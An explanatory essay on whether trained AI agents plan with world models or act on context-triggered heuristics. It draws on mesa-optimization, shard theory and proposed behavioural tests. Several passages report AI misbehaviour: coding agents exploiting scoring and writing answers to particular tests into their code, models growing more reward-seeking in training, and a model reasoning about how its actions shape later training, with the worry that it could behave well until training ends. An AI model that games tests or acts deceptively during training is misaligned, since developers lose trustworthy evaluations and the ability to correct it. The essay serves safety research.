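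Search adds almost nothing to the total when there are two situations, but with 20 it doubles the total and takes up all the training. With *N* situations, another bit of search is worth having as long as it uses fewer than *N* bits of training.

The model depends heavily on its assumption that every situation needs a different policy. Every maze has its own sequence of turns, but a wall-follower can escape from a million loop-free mazes with one rule. We should therefore count all the situations that one simple rule can handle as a single situation. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of *N* is vague, because we can divide an environment into situations at several levels of detail.

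The model is compatible with the evidence from bakeries and stock markets, even though scarce data favoured simple rules in those cases and little training per situation favours search in the model. An agent with little training per situation can't learn a separate response to each one, so it needs a method that works across many. A simple rule will do if the situations share a helpful structure, as tables of data often do. Search will do if the agent can predict the results of its actions accurately, as it can in chess.

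Hubinger and colleagues also argue that pressure for short programs during training favours search, because a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Pressure for quick answers favours stored heuristics, which move the work into training. They add that search is more practical for a network that can save intermediate results, because it has more time to compute. This matters for language models that write out their reasoning before acting, since they can store partial results in the text.

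Search may also be hard for training to produce, because training usually improves a network in small steps and a partial search algorithm may be no better than none. This was a serious reason for doubt in 2019, but the Sokoban agent has since learned to plan from ordinary reward, though its network's design suits the puzzle.

### Context-triggered heuristics

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed *shard theory* to explain how human values form. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to this moment, such as deciding to spend time with the friend, and similar situations then trigger those thoughts more readily. Each such influence on decisions is a *shard*, and a person has many shards that are active in different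 contexts.

Turner gives the example of a circuit that makes an AI agent grab rubbish when rubbish appears near the centre of its view. Betley (2026) argues in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* for describing language models in similar terms, as collections of computations that particular contexts can activate.

A shard can be much more sophisticated than a reflex. According to *Shard Theory*, a short reference page, some may be capable enough to be described as negotiating with one another. Several shards could also use the same world model to compare plans, so shard theory doesn't imply that an agent lacks one. It differs from Hubinger and colleagues' picture mainly in how the agent uses its model. A mesa-optimizer ranks plans by a single objective, whereas an agent made of shards may rank the same plans differently in different contexts.

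*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains how a mixture like this could earn the highest possible reward in training. Suppose developers score a coding agent by the number of tests its code passes plus a rating from another model. An agent with one motivation to pass tests and another to please the rater could get the top score, even if neither motivation operated outside its own context. Anthropic researchers have produced a model that tries to exploit the scoring when it writes code but behaves well in conversation.

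Narrow habits are at a disadvantage whenever training introduces an unfamiliar environment, because none of them fits and reward strengthens whatever more general strategy works there. But a few motivations may be enough if developers use only a few scoring methods.

### Varied training and general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, expresses arguments of this kind mathematically. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

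The amount of computation matters because it limits how much practice each local trick gets when training is spread over many environments. Suppose an agent trains for 10,000 episodes, divided equally among its environments. A local trick improves only through practice in its own environment. A general habit improves through practice in any environment, though episodes from other environments count half as much. With ten environments, each local trick gets 1,000 episodes of practice, and the general habit gets the equivalent of 5,500. With 1,000 environments, each trick gets only ten episodes, while the habit still gets the equivalent of 5,005.

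Variety favours only some general habits. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which reward-seeking competes with local skills. In this model, more varied training leads to reward-seeking if thinking about reward improves performance on average and transfers between environments at least as well as local skills do. An agent that seldom thinks about reward at the start can still become a reward-seeker, but only if its training is more varied. The model assumes that learning a task through reward-seeking doesn't help the agent do it through local skills, or vice versa, which the paper describes as unrealistic.

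The evidence from large models is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run and taught each that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways for us to tell whether variety of training explains the different results.

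Even if the prediction is right, a strategy that works across environments need not involve planning. "Run the tests after every change" works in almost any software project, and so does arithmetic. Reward-seeking may or may not involve planning, because *The behavioral selection model* uses "motivation" to describe an agent's behaviour and makes no claim about the mechanism behind it. Varied training is therefore better evidence that an agent will use general methods than that it will plan by comparing the outcomes of possible actions.

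### From having a model to using one

Before developers reward a language model for completing tasks, it has already learned from a vast number of descriptions of software, offices and people, so an agent built on it starts with much of the knowledge that, according to the theorems, a general agent must have. Whether the agent uses a world model is therefore more informative than whether it contains one. For example, the network that gave taxi directions had an accurate map but still seemed to navigate by compass direction, and Leela's network sometimes found the winning line but played a different move.

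Pretraining also affects which behaviors reward can reinforce. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* notes that reward evaluates only what a model tries. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a model's starting tendencies have a lasting effect on what it learns. If pretraining makes a language model likely to answer customers from a familiar script, and the script works, later training may never push it to plan.

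Reward can still do more than select from existing habits. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) studied an artificial grammar in which they knew exactly what the pretraining contained, and concluded that reinforcement learning can combine simple skills into new strategies. A forecast based only on pretraining would miss these strategies.

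### Three forecasts

Suppose a company trains a support agent to handle refunds by a fixed workflow. The agent confirms the customer's identity, finds the order, checks that it is less than 30 days old, and then either issues the refund or passes the case to a person. In training, it has one goal, sees thousands of examples of each step, and gets immediate error reports from a database. It doesn't know the customer's circumstances at first, but it can learn them by asking a few questions. We should expect the agent to have a state representation that tracks the stage of the case, and a stored response for each stage. It will probably plan very little, even if the underlying language model could do more.

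Customers who try to cheat are the main threat to this forecast. They may search for wording that triggers a payment, which would favour an agent that could anticipate their intentions. But the company could also add a simple rule, such as passing every unusual request to a person.

The rows of the table conflict for a coding agent trained on many software projects. The projects vary widely and bugs depend on code the agent hasn't read, which favours a general understanding of how programs behave. But tests often take only seconds, and the agent can undo its edits. Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model suits this environment unusually well, because the agent can run a program instead of predicting what it will do.

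Training on code repositories will most likely produce general habits, such as reproducing an error before trying to fix it, combined with short-range predictions about each edit. The agent should plan further ahead where tests take hours or where an early design decision constrains everything that follows. The scoring may also vary much less than the code. If passing tests earns reward in every repository, a tendency to satisfy tests will earn reward in all of them, including those with faulty tests. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, AI systems already write answers to particular tests into their code.

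The case for planning is much stronger for a general assistant that is given long, unfamiliar tasks. Suppose it has to organise a conference whose speakers need visas. If it buys non-refundable flights before the visas arrive, it may not discover the mistake for weeks and can't undo it. Such tasks are too varied for the assistant to store a response to each. Their effective horizon is also long, because random behaviour would almost never complete one. We should expect the assistant to plan with a world model and use heuristics to narrow down the options, as in Simon's account of chess.

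That forecast assumes the assistant trained on such tasks. If developers rewarded it mainly for short tasks with quick feedback, its internals will reflect those tasks, whatever users later ask it to do. It might organise the conference by following a checklist from pretraining, and do well until something happens that the checklist doesn't cover.

### Tests that separate the hypotheses

To test such a forecast, researchers need to make a change after which a stored response and a plan lead to different actions. They also need to record the agent's first action after the change, because a feedback rule can recover after one failure and may then look like planning. The agent's weights must stay fixed during the test so that it can't learn a new response.

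Animal psychologists developed a test of this kind called *outcome devaluation*. In experiments that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported in 1981, rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenters then made the food unappealing by pairing it with illness, away from the lever. When they returned the rats to the lever, they provided no food, so the rats couldn't learn from the results of pressing. A rat that presses because it expects food it wants should now press less, while one that presses out of habit should continue. Rats trained for much longer often keep pressing.

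A rat or a robot could pass this test without planning. It might store a forecast of where each action eventually leads, known as a *successor representation*, and combine it with the current value of each place:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M(s,a,s')\,r(s').$$

Here $M(s,a,s')$ is the expected number of future visits to $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits usually counting for less, and $r(s')$ is the value of being in $s'$. If a state loses its value, the agent's choice can change immediately. But the stored visit counts come from past journeys, so they will be wrong if a door has locked since then.

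We can apply four tests to our robot in its ring of four rooms. All the doors now work, and the robot usually goes from A through D to collect parcels from C. Before each test, the robot learns one new fact somewhere other than A, and then starts from A.

| Test | New fact or task | Stored moves | Stored forecasts | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome devaluation | Parcels in C are worthless, but those in B are not | Towards D | Towards B | Towards B |
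| Blocked route | The door between D and C is locked, and the robot must reach C | Towards D | Towards D | Towards B |
| New goal | Visit B, then D | A familiar or default move | No preference | Towards B |
| Altered dynamics | The steering is reversed, and the robot must reach B | The usual command, which now leads to D | The usual command | The opposite command |

The last three tests distinguish a planner from a robot with stored forecasts, and outcome devaluation distinguishes both from a robot with stored moves. For the new goal, the robot with stored forecasts has no preference because B and D are equally close and its forecasts don't include an order of visits. A robot that followed a compass towards each destination in turn would pass this test without planning, so researchers should also use goals for which heading straight towards the destination is wrong.

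The larger theories predict different patterns of results. A mesa-optimizer with an up-to-date model should pass in most contexts, because it uses the same search everywhere. An agent made of shards may pass in one context and fail in another, even when the two tests have the same structure. If van der Weij and colleagues are right and planning is one of the strategies that transfer well, agents with more varied training should pass in more contexts, given equal computation. Finding no such trend would count against planning as the general strategy, though some other habit might still have spread across contexts.

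For the support agent, researchers could announce that a voucher it often offers has expired, or disable its usual way of finding orders. The coding agent is harder to test. If its instructions say that the existing tests are wrong and that users will judge the program by its behaviour, an agent with a habit of satisfying tests will keep doing so. But so will a planner that wants reward and believes its grader still uses the tests. Højmark and colleagues' method helps because it changes what a model believes its grader wants, and behaviour that changes with that belief isn't a fixed habit.

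An agent that can plan may still fail a test that introduces a change, because it didn't notice the change or didn't update its model. Researchers should therefore check separately whether it can report the change. Passing is also ambiguous if training included similar changes. *Learning Not to Learn* (2020) describes agents that took a shorter route back to a large reward they had found, and switched to a smaller, easier reward when time was running out. It calls both hallmarks of model-based behaviour, but a stored rule to take the small reward late in an episode would produce the same switch. The best tests combine familiar elements in a way that training never did, and researchers should follow them up by intervening on the agent's internals.

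### Safety with and without planning

Two agents can do equally well in training and then fail in very different ways. Højmark and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, so it runs past the coin if the coin is elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a maze-solving agent that trains with only red doors and learns to seek red things instead of doors. In a new maze with blue doors, it might still navigate expertly, but to some other red object.

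Failures that occur when a learned correlation stops holding are hard to anticipate because nobody knows all the correlations an agent has learned. Inspecting an agent's plans won't help if it doesn't make any. A language model can also write a sensible plan and then act on habit, so approving the plan may give an inspector false confidence. The most useful safeguards for such agents are broad testing, limits on what they can do, and a way for people to intervene when conditions change.

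A planning agent should handle a locked door or a changed rule better than an agent that relies on simple heuristics. Its plan also gives inspectors something to examine, if they can find it. But a planning agent can also get around obstacles that its developers put there deliberately, and it could anticipate that training itself will be an obstacle. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that a language model reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions might affect later training. In the paper's examples, the model was protecting goals that it thought matched its developers' intentions. A model with other goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended.

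The best argument that future agents will rely mainly on heuristics is that developers can choose environments where heuristics work. Companies have good reasons to create such environments by dividing work into standard procedures, providing quick feedback and making mistakes reversible. Pretraining supplies many ready-made responses, and training does not push the model to replace any that already earn full reward. Redwood Research describes current misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent", which is easier to explain by a mixture of habits than by a single objective.

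However, people also want agents for work that has no standard procedure. As tasks become longer and more varied, stored responses cover less of them, and an agent gains more from working out what to do in each case. Language models already have much of the knowledge this requires, and written reasoning gives them room to use it. Redwood Research also says that the misbehaviour increasingly resembles the pursuit of high scores. This argument is more persuasive than the one for heuristics when the agent is a general assistant, but less persuasive when it has a fixed workflow.

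Developers can influence which kind of agent they get. Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting each system to a narrow task and combining many such systems for broader abilities, which should make learned search less likely. But the combination can fail when a case doesn't fit any of the narrow agents, and the planning may move to the system that chooses among them. Developers who use this design would need to test that coordinator as a planner, even if every agent under it appears to rely only on simple heuristics.
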